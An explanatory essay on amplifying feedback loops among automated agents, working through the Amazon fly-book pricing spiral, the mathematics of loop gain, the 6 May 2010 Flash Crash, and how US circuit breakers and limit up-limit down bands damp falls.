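# Destabilising feedback loops among interacting AI agents

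## How two pricing programs drove a book to $24 million

Automated agents are programs that act without a person approving each step. They set prices, place orders and answer messages. When several of them interact, each agent's actions affect what the others do, and their reactions in turn affect the first agent. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output returns as its input. Some loops damp a disturbance, as a thermostat does when it brings a room back to its set temperature, but others amplify it, so a small error can become a large one before anybody steps in.

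*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists feedback loops among the ways groups of AI systems can go wrong, under the heading "destabilising dynamics". Its main example is the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. A footnote gives a simpler example from Amazon, with arithmetic that readers can check on a calculator.

### The book about flies

In April 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, profnath for $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook for $2,198,177.95. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* records bordeebook's price.

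Eisen worked out how the two prices were linked by repeatedly reloading the page. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that once a day profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.26843, an increase of about 27%, so they doubled roughly every three rounds.

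| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,676 |
| 5 | $5,680,528 | $7,217,616 |
| 10 | $18,651,746 | $23,698,703 |

Every row after the first is calculated by multiplication, and the results fit the prices Eisen saw. Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. The peak he noted, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93 (plus $3.99 shipping), less than $100 from the calculated figure. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), drawing on CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, so ten rounds in ten days is about right.

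Nobody recorded the starting price. If it was around $135, the price took about 51 rounds to reach its peak, or seven weeks at one round a day. Presumably, neither seller checked the price for most of that time.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. Profnath had a copy to sell and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin because it would then have to buy the book elsewhere. Either program would make one adjustment and stop if it faced a human seller with a fixed price. Prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and neither seller chose that product. Given profnath's multiplier of 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have sent prices upward. Eisen also remarked that neither program had a "sanity check" that capped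 the book's price.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much, so its program was evidently applying the same rule. It is unclear who lowered profnath's price. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon employee had probably spotted the prices and corrected them manually, while Gawker credited the sellers. Whoever did it must also have changed profnath's rule, or both prices would have started climbing again.

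Eisen doubted that the lab had stumbled on the only case. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) provides some evidence of how common the conditions for such loops are. The researchers collected the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over four months. They looked for sellers whose prices tracked a target, such as the lowest price on offer, and identified 543 who were very likely using programs. Products with such sellers had markedly more volatile prices. Loops may not have caused the volatility, since sellers may simply use programs for products whose prices already fluctuate, but the findings do mean that programs reacting to other programs were an ordinary part of the marketplace.

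### Gain

The figure 1.26843 is the loop's gain, the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before. If profnath's price had been a dollar too high one morning, the error would have grown to $1.27 the next day and $10.78 after ten days. With a gain below 1, it would have shrunk.

On Amazon each new price replaces the old one. In a market where agents sell because the price is falling, each fall comes on top of the last, so the total is what matters. Call the first fall x and the gain g. The fall provokes sales that push the price down by a further gx, those provoke g²x, and so on. The total T consists of the first fall plus the loop's response to everything, T = x + gT, which gives

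T = x/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. With g = 0.5 the disturbance doubles; with g = 0.9 it grows tenfold. At g = 1 every round adds another x and the sum never settles. Above 1 the rounds themselves get bigger. From there on only something outside the loop can stop it: a person, a rule that halts trading, or sellers with nothing left to sell.

Now take a market with N agents. What follows is a simplified illustration, and no real market is this tidy. Each agent sells q shares for every 1% that the price falls, and each share sold lowers the price by λ%. This λ is the price impact, how far the price moves for each unit bought or sold. A 1% fall makes the agents sell Nq shares between them, and those sales lower the price by Nqλ%. So

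g = Nqλ

Let q be 10 shares and λ be 0.0004. The value of λ comes from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which simulates a market of LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions and other software carries them out. With 200 agents, the gain is 0.8. After a 1% shock, the agents sell 2,000 shares and the price falls another 0.8%. They then sell 1,600 shares and it falls another 0.64%, and so on until the total fall reaches 5%. With 240 agents, the gain is 0.96 and the same shock leads to a total fall of 25%. With 250 or more agents, the fall has no limit.

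Adding 40 identical agents increases the fall from 5% to 25%. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this, because a single agent has a gain of 0.004 and turns a 1% fall into a 1.004% fall. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, and the formula quantifies one risk of doing so.

The illustration is too simple. "No limit" assumes that agents never run out of shares. If each of the 250 agents held 300 shares and sold them all, the price would stop falling at 31%, which is still a large fall. The illustration also assumes that nobody buys, but the gain depends on how many more agents sell than buy. If 50 of the 240 agents bought 10 shares per 1% fall while the other 190 sold 10, the buyers would cancel out 50 of the sellers. The gain would drop from 0.96 to 0.56, and the shock that ended at 25% would end at about 2.3%.

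Researchers have tried to measure something close to gain in real markets. They fit a Hawkes model, in which each event (here a change in price) makes further events more likely for a while, and estimate its branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, did this in windows of 10 to 30 minutes for every day from 1998 to 2010. They found that the ratio in US markets had risen, and that growth in trading activity did not explain the rise. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, reports a later, contradictory result that the ratio for futures on the S&P 500 share index had stayed constant over a decade, at a value very close to 1. The disagreement is partly about how to estimate the ratio, and the review does not resolve it. The ratio counts price changes, most of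 them tiny and many of them in opposite directions, so a long chain of them may produce little overall change in price. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't mean that a market is always close to collapse.

### Delay, thin liquidity and herding

The formula treats g as fixed and the agents as reacting instantly to the current price. In practice, g varies and the agents react with a delay, and these differences mostly make the feedback loop less stable.

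Delay slows each round of an amplifying loop, which gives people more time, but it can make a damping loop unstable. For example, buyers might act each round to close 80% of the gap they see between an asset's price and what they think it is worth. If they see the current price, a gap of 1% shrinks to 0.2% and then to 0.04%. If the price they see is two rounds old, they keep buying after the gap has closed, and the price rises to 1.56% above their valuation before falling to 2.15% below it. The delay alone causes these growing swings, since the buyers have the same aim and respond with the same strength in both cases.

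Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much. When it falls, each share sold moves the price further, so λ and g rise. Liquidity tends to fall when prices become erratic, because those who normally stand ready to buy hold back. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* allows for this by letting price impact rise up to fivefold as volatility rises. At five times the original λ, the threshold in the illustration falls from 250 agents to 50. A rise of just a quarter would take 200 agents from a gain of 0.8 to a gain of 1. A loop that starts out damped can therefore reach the threshold as prices fall.

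Herding is when many agents take the same action at about the same time, either because they imitate one another or because they share models and data. It can work in two ways, which are easy to confuse. In the first, agents all react to the same piece of news. If 200 agents each sell 300 shares on one headline, they sell 60,000 shares and the price falls 24% before any of them has reacted to a price. The fall comes from a very large x, not from a loop. In the second, agents all react to falling prices in the same way, which removes the buyers who would have offset the sellers and so raises g. Acting in the same instant makes either kind worse, because the sales use up the standing offers to buy before new ones can arrive.

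### Shared models and speed

Hammond and colleagues think AI will make herding more likely. Leading models cost so much to train that few companies can build them, so many seemingly different agents may run on the same few models. Those models' training data also overlaps. If the models all respond to the market in the same way, thousands of agents with different owners could buy or sell at the same time.

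This is a reasonable conjecture, but according to a footnote in the same report, newer developers had recently produced cheap, top-tier models, which would spread agents over more models. Agents that share a model may also react differently to some events, and agents on different models may react alike. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three models from three companies mostly sold on the same bad headline but responded differently when the price was falling without such news. In the terms used above, this result is stronger evidence for a large x than for a high g.

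The other part of Hammond and colleagues' diagnosis is speed. Feedback loops also drive arms races and the collapse of ecosystems, which can take years, but flash crashes (steep falls in price that largely reverse within minutes or hours) happen much faster. Competition pushes trading firms towards programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so people respond too late when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect more instability wherever more of the agents are fast, and they propose enforced pauses as one remedy.

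The same chapter lists other kinds of unstable behaviour besides feedback loops. In a cycle, the agents keep changing their strategies in response to each other, going round without settling. In chaos, tiny initial differences lead to entirely different outcomes, which makes prediction hopeless. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the whole system's behaviour after a small change in its conditions. A feedback loop can produce one, as when the 250th agent joins the market above.

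The Amazon case only partly fits the speed argument, because the loop ran just once a day. Anyone could see the prices, but nobody was watching, and the loop continued until the book cost more than $23 million. No one seems to have lost money, since no buyer accepted the price. But the loop was slow only because of how those two sellers had set up their programs. Chen and colleagues note that by 2016 Amazon's documentation allowed sellers to change a price every 20 minutes. At that pace, the whole climb from $135 would take 17 hours, and much of it could happen while a seller was asleep.

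Agents built on language models are not especially fast currently. Those in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* decide once every 240 seconds, far more slowly than conventional trading programs, so the worry about speed applies to them less directly than the worry about shared models. There was also little direct evidence of the dynamics described in Hammond and colleagues' report when it appeared. In *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the report, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Hammond and colleagues write that researchers had studied them mainly in small, abstract games with simple learning programs.

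## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered in about 36 minutes, and some 20,000 trades went through at absurd prices. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together. Their staffs published preliminary findings in May and final findings on 30 September, both listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Most retellings follow the September report, though researchers have since disputed parts of it.

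The crash began in the E-Mini S&P 500, a futures contract that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or about $55,000 that day, and the two sides settle in cash at expiry. Investors use E-Minis to bet on the whole market or to protect shares they own, since a seller of E-Minis gains when the index falls. SPY, a fund that trades on stock exchanges, tracks the same index, so the two prices should move together. If the E-Mini becomes too cheap, arbitrageurs buy it, sell SPY or the underlying shares, and keep the difference. These trades pull the two prices back together and also spread selling from the futures market to shares.

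### Thirty-six minutes

Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%. According to the staff report, standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

*The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the staff's account of what came next. At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took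 account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly, were among the first buyers. So were arbitrageurs, who sold SPY and individual shares at the same time. But between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and the E-Mini fell about 3%. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all the volume, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect because the same few firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

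By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's Stop Logic software then paused trading for five seconds. Stop Logic does this when a chain of stop orders, which turn into live orders once the price reaches a set level, would move the E-Mini by more than 6 index points (about 0.6%). During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. The price steadied at once and soon began to climb. In their May 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues put the fall from 2:32 to the pause at 5.1% and the rise over the next 23 minutes at 6.4%.

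Many individual shares went on falling after the futures had turned. Large price moves had triggered automatic pauses in trading firms' systems, and while staff worked out whether it was safe to continue, many firms quoted worse prices or withdrew altogether. Stop orders from ordinary investors kept arriving, but there were hardly any buyers. Some orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent that dealers posted to satisfy a formal duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 the E-Mini and most shares were almost back where they had started.

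The $1 trillion loss often attributed to the crash is roughly the market's fall from the previous day's close to its lowest point, and a good part of that fall came before 2:32. The CFTC valued the whole US stock market at about $13 trillion, and the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest, which implies a loss of about $1.2 trillion. The E-Mini fell 5.1% after 2:32. If shares in general fell as far, they lost about $660 billion in that drop and recovered nearly all of it within half an hour. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* also confuses the day's fall with the crash, giving the 9% as the Dow's loss over 20 minutes.

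### The volume loop

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume can increase its own selling, because its sales add to the volume that determines how much it sells in the next minute. Resale makes this worse because a contract that changes hands five times in a minute counts as five contracts of volume, even if none of the buyers wants to keep it.

A small calculation shows how strong this could be. It is an illustration and does not come from the staff report. Let B be the volume that would have traded in any minute without the program, and S the number of contracts the program sells. Suppose that each contract it sells produces k contracts of volume in total, counting the first sale and all the resales. Next minute's sales are then

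S' = 0.09(B + kS)

One extra contract sold now leads to 0.09k extra contracts a minute later, so the loop's gain is 0.09k. If that is below 1, sales settle at

S = 0.09B/(1 − 0.09k)

With k = 5 this is about 1.8 times 0.09B. Sales run away only if k exceeds about 11. Taking B as 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales per minute would develop like this:

| Minute | k = 5 (gain 0.45) | k = 10 (gain 0.9) | k = 12 (gain 1.08) |
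|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 2,610 | 3,420 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 2,975 | 4,878 | 5,844 |
| 5 | 3,212 | 7,371 | 10,560 |
| 10 | 3,272 | 11,724 | 26,076 |
| Limit | 3,273 | 18,000 | none |

The threshold matters less over so short a time. After five minutes, a loop with a gain of 0.9 has already quadrupled the program's sales, which is close to the increase from the loop that never settles. The program also had only 75,000 contracts to sell, so no version of the loop could have run for long.

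It is doubtful that the real program followed this path. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or some 2,600 a minute. The staff report has high-frequency traders trading nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, just over a third of the total, which implies a total of about 420,000. Nine per cent of that is around 38,000, more than the program sold in the whole thirteen minutes. Even allowing for the one-minute lag, the program seems to have fallen well behind its target just when the loop should have been strongest. One possible reason is that about half its sell orders were limit orders, which wait for a buyer at a stated price or better, and a falling market can leave such orders behind. (That proportion comes from Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study is discussed below. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders for immediate execution at all.)

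The firm sold the remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the firm was selling until 2:51, so it must have sold about 7,000 a minute while the price was rising. Heavy selling by this program was therefore not enough to push the price down, and its effect also depended on who was there to buy.

### What the high-frequency traders did

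Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that traded a lot but held little, ending each day with a position that averaged no more than 5% of their volume and staying close to that position minute by minute. They called the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the other nearly 200 market makers. They classified accounts using only the three days before the crash, so unusual trading on 6 May could not change an account's group.

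The 16 accounts made up 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May, when total volume more than doubled to 5.1 million contracts. Their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' holdings stayed under 1,500. Together, the two groups could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale.

To test whether either group changed its behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues compared its purchases in each second with the change in price during that second and the 20 before it. Normally, when the price fell by one tick (0.25 index points), the high-frequency traders as a group sold about 31 contracts more than in a flat second, while market makers bought about 15 more. While prices were crashing, the high-frequency traders' response hardly changed, but market makers bought only about 1 contract more in the same second and sold about 11 one second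 later. Changes in the market makers' response at longer delays roughly offset these, so Kirilenko and colleagues describe a shift in timing. In such a fast market, though, buying that comes some seconds late may do little to support prices.

The finding that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash is imprecise, and a moderate change could have gone undetected. The crash lasted only about 800 seconds, and the margin of error on the estimate for these traders is about 14 contracts either way, nearly half the estimate's normal size. The whole regression explains about 2% of the second-to-second variation in their holdings.

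Even if high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour, they may still have made the fall worse. Thin liquidity raises a loop's gain, so selling 31 contracts per tick pushes the price down far more when buyers are offering to take only 1,050 contracts than it does in a deep market. High-frequency traders also tended to take the last offers at a given price. On 3 to 5 May they made 34% of all aggressive sales (those that take a standing offer to buy), but 55% of those made just before the highest price buyers were offering fell. On 6 May the figures were 26% and 39%.

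The 2014 draft concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it", by trading ahead of slower participants. People still quote that sentence, but it isn't in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*. The published version makes no causal claim, because prices and holdings affect each other within the same second and its method cannot separate the two effects. The draft's claim may well be right, but the evidence for it is a mechanism and a pattern of trading, and nobody has measured how many of the 5.1 percentage points this trading explains.

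### Why so few buyers arrived

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) examines the links between markets. Normally a large seller of E-Minis reaches buyers elsewhere without knowing it, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell SPY to investors on the stock exchanges. Menkveld (2017) explains that when arbitrage weakens, the seller reaches only local buyers, so a small part of the market has to absorb a sale that the whole market could have absorbed.

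They found that prices in different venues diverged shortly before the crash, and that the securities whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest point, a trader could have bought E-Minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Traders seeking a profit would normally close such a gap almost immediately. Yueshen estimates in an INSEAD Knowledge article that the gap cost the large seller, Waddell & Reed, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale, which would make the firm a victim of the crash.

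This fits poorly with the official account, in which arbitrage spread the selling to shares. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed the links between markets for making the crash worse. Menkveld and Yueshen's account and the official one can both be true if arbitrage spread the selling at first and then broke down. Trading records lend this some support. During the fall, long-term investors sold far more contracts than other long-term investors bought, and a group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the difference, so some arbitrage was probably still taking place. The order of events matters for preventing a repeat, because the official account supports loosening the links between markets, while Menkveld and Yueshen's supports making them sturdier. They call their evidence "suggestive", and a gap between prices could be an early symptom of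 whatever was driving buyers away rather than a cause.

Fragmentation has better support as an explanation for what happened to individual shares. Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012) measured how widely trading in each security was spread across venues, and found that this helped explain which securities had extreme price moves. Exchange-traded funds whose trades reached stub quotes tended to be among the more fragmented.

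David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that the trouble began earlier in the day. Market makers always risk buying from someone who knows more than they do. If sellers keep turning out to be right, market makers lose money on what they buy, and the order flow is called "toxic". The researchers divided the day's trading into blocks of equal volume, estimated the imbalance between buying and selling in each, and averaged it over recent blocks. This measure, called VPIN, was abnormally high in the hours before the crash. Market makers facing such losses would trade less or leave the market, and those who had already bought would sell, which could start a feedback loop without any single huge order.

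The thinning of offers before 2:32 is consistent with this. But Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed VPIN's usefulness as a warning, arguing in 2014 that it peaked after the crash and mostly reflected the amount of trading. An imbalance also doesn't show that the sellers had better information. Waddell & Reed was hedging its shares, but its program would have looked just as toxic as an informed seller to a firm on the other side of the trade.

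### Waddell & Reed and Navinder Sarao

Waddell & Reed objected to being singled out, arguing that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, according to FOW. Others in the industry agreed. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports complaints that regulators had ignored another, unnamed seller, whose 3,000 contracts had broken through several levels of offers, while the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, defended the investigation.

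The 1% figure is accurate, but it compares the sale with the day's total volume, most of which came from firms that repeatedly bought and sold the same contracts and did not intend to hold 75,000 of them overnight. A better comparison is with the investors who took lasting positions. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers among them sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. The program sold about 35,000 over the same minutes. Without it, the two sides would have been nearly equal, assuming everybody else had traded as they did. This is the best evidence for the official account, although the assumption is a big one, and the rapid selling during the recovery still needs explaining.

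In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini market and contributing to the crash. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to give other traders a false picture of supply. For more than two hours on 6 May his program kept large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. The authorities estimated that these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all standing sell orders. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing.

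His guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but no one has shown how much his spoofing contributed to the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash. His orders could have deterred buyers or prompted other programs to sell, and even a small effect of either kind might have mattered a lot in a market already short of buyers. The staff report, written more than four years before his arrest, does not mention him.

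### Which links are established

The trade records leave little doubt that a very large automated sale met a market with few buyers, that high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts among themselves, and that market makers stopped cushioning price falls as they happened. The disturbance also clearly spread from futures to shares, where firms withdrew and left some securities with no real buyers. The evidence that higher volume led to faster selling is much weaker. The selling program was instructed to sell faster as volume rose, but its actual sales suggest that this had little effect during the fall. There is still dispute over how much the high-frequency traders amplified the drop, whether the breakdown of arbitrage helped to cause it, and what Sarao's orders added.

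More data might narrow these disagreements, but outsiders are unlikely to get it. The CFTC closed academic access to the records after Kirilenko and colleagues' first results came out, and the team warned in its 2014 draft that other researchers were unlikely ever to be able to check those results. Outsiders also cannot read the rules that the firms' programs followed that afternoon, or rerun the afternoon with one suspected cause removed.

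The five-second pause was also a single event, so it cannot establish whether pausing trading stopped the fall. The fall ended at the pause, but bargain hunters might have arrived at that price anyway. The recovery cannot be explained by Waddell & Reed finishing its sales, because it still had more than half of its contracts to sell.

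## Circuit breakers and other ways to damp a crash

The five-second pause of 2010 came from a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses or limits trading for everyone when a price moves too far. A pause doesn't remove anyone's reason for selling, so if it helps, it does so by giving buyers time to notice a low price and place orders, which lowers the price impact of selling and therefore the loop's gain. If no buyers turn up, trading resumes with the same gain and perhaps more sellers waiting.

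The designer of a circuit breaker has to choose what triggers it and which reference price to use. A rule that compares the price with yesterday's close responds to how far the price has fallen, while one that uses a recent average responds mostly to how fast. The halt must be long enough for people to find out what is happening, but investors who need cash can't sell while it lasts. If it covers only some markets, traders may move their selling to the others, or be unable to see prices they rely on. Trading can restart with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price, or simply resume with whatever orders are there.

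Exchanges can also choose between halting trade and limiting prices. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) models both in a simulated exchange hit by erroneous orders. Under its price limit, a sell order priced below the floor enters the market at the floor. Under its halt, nobody can place or cancel orders for a fixed time, but the period of erroneous orders continues to elapse, so a long enough halt can outlast the error.

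### The US rules in 2026

The market-wide breaker depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, but a fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any time.

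The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made these thresholds permanent, recounts how regulators arrived at them. The first breaker, introduced in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points. A fall of that size was 12% at the time but only 4.5% by 1996, because share prices had risen. Regulators later switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%. The 9% fall of 6 May 2010 did not reach it, and in 2012 they lowered it to 7%.

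A second rule, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), keeps the price of each individual share within a band around its average over the past five minutes. It applies from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The LULD Plan sets the band at 5% either way for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and for some exchange-traded products. For most other shares above $3 the band is 10%, and cheaper shares have wider bands. The 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

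When the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower band, the share enters a "limit state". Trading can continue, but not below the band. If traders execute or cancel all the orders at the band within 15 seconds, the limit state ends. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which it can extend by another five. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year. About 11% of them led to pauses, for a total of 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day.

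Overnight trading has weaker protection. On 6 December 2026, major US exchanges were due to begin trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that analysts expected thin volume and larger price swings. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides for bands of 20% around prices from earlier that day, but reaching a band does not trigger a pause. An exchange can choose to halt a share, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night because more buyers and sellers are expected to be trading afterwards.

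### A four-minute fall under LULD

A 5% band does not limit a fall to 5%, because the average falls too. Suppose a large company's shares have been trading calmly at $100 and then fall steadily by about $2.02 a minute, with trades evenly spaced in time. After four minutes the price is $91.94. The last five minutes consist of one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $95.97, so

average = (1 × 100 + 4 × 95.97)/5 = 96.77

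The lower band is 95% of that, or $91.94. The price has therefore fallen about 8% by the time it touches the band.

| Minute | Price | Five-minute average | Band if the average updates constantly | Band under the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $95.00 | $95.00 |
| 1 | $97.98 | $99.80 | $94.81 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $95.97 | $99.19 | $94.23 | $95.00 |
| 3 | $93.95 | $98.19 | $93.28 | $94.05 (already reached) |
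| 4 | $91.94 | $96.77 | $91.94 | – |

The last column differs because the real reference price changes only when the new average is at least 1% away from it and at least 30 seconds have passed since the last change. In this example, the average reaches $99 after about 2 minutes 14 seconds, and the band drops to $94.05. The price reaches the band 43 seconds later, having fallen just under 6%. The real rule also averages over trades, not over time, so a burst of trading during the fall would lower the average faster and let the price fall further before reaching the band.

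A slower decline can go much further. At $1 a minute, the average settles $2.50 above the price, which is well inside the band. Even with the real rule's delays, the share would lose about 41% over 41 minutes before LULD stopped the fall. LULD therefore limits sudden falls, and the market-wide breaker stops slower ones only if they bring down the whole index.

### Three tests

US share prices plunged at the opening on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds like SPY. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but nearly half of the underlying shares did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning, so traders had trouble working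 out what the funds were worth. Fund prices fell far below the value of their holdings, and the limit up-limit down (LULD) mechanism then halted trading in the funds too.

Reopening was also difficult. In SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a summary by a trade association for securities firms, a witness says market makers often stayed out of the auctions that ended the halts, which kept the cycle going. The missing share prices can't be the whole explanation, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* later recommended extending halts until the imbalance between buy and sell orders had cleared.

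China's market-wide breaker did worse. It came into force on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute halt if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and a closure for the rest of the day at 7%. The index fell 5% that day at 1:12 p.m. By 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7% and the market closed. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how the two days affected volatility, traders' behaviour and related markets.

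In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the US circuit breaker halted trading four times, each time at the 7% threshold. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) gives the times and closing prices, and the 2022 order gives the lows.

| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
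| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism mostly worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The futures market was slower, because its staff halted trading by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute, which is a long time for trading programs, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands during these delays across the four days.

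It is much harder to tell whether the halts calmed anyone. The exchanges' own study concluded that they did, because prices became less volatile afterwards. The SEC found this inconclusive because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when share prices are normally most volatile, and volatility usually subsides over the following hours anyway. It did accept that the halts had done no apparent harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes around the halts with changes in a control group. It reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after reopening, but that trading also increased, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most.

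The index fell further after every one of these halts, but the halts didn't necessarily fail. A halt can interrupt a feedback loop, but it can't remove investors' other reasons to sell, and in this case they had good reason to think the pandemic had made companies worth less.

### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may also cause some of the selling it is meant to contain, through the "magnet effect". Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely.

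*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically by comparing the same market with and without a breaker, so any difference in prices must come from the breaker. The effect arises even without panic. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so holding shares into one is risky. As the market nears the threshold, investors want to hold fewer shares, and the price has to fall far enough for somebody else to take them. This pressure grows as the threshold gets closer, and volatility rises faster and faster. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that having a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

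The prospect of a halt makes each agent sell more shares for every 1% fall. If the 200 agents in the earlier illustration each sold 12 shares instead of 10, the loop's gain would rise from 0.8 to 0.96, and a 1% shock would grow into a 25% fall instead of a 5% one, unless trading halted first.

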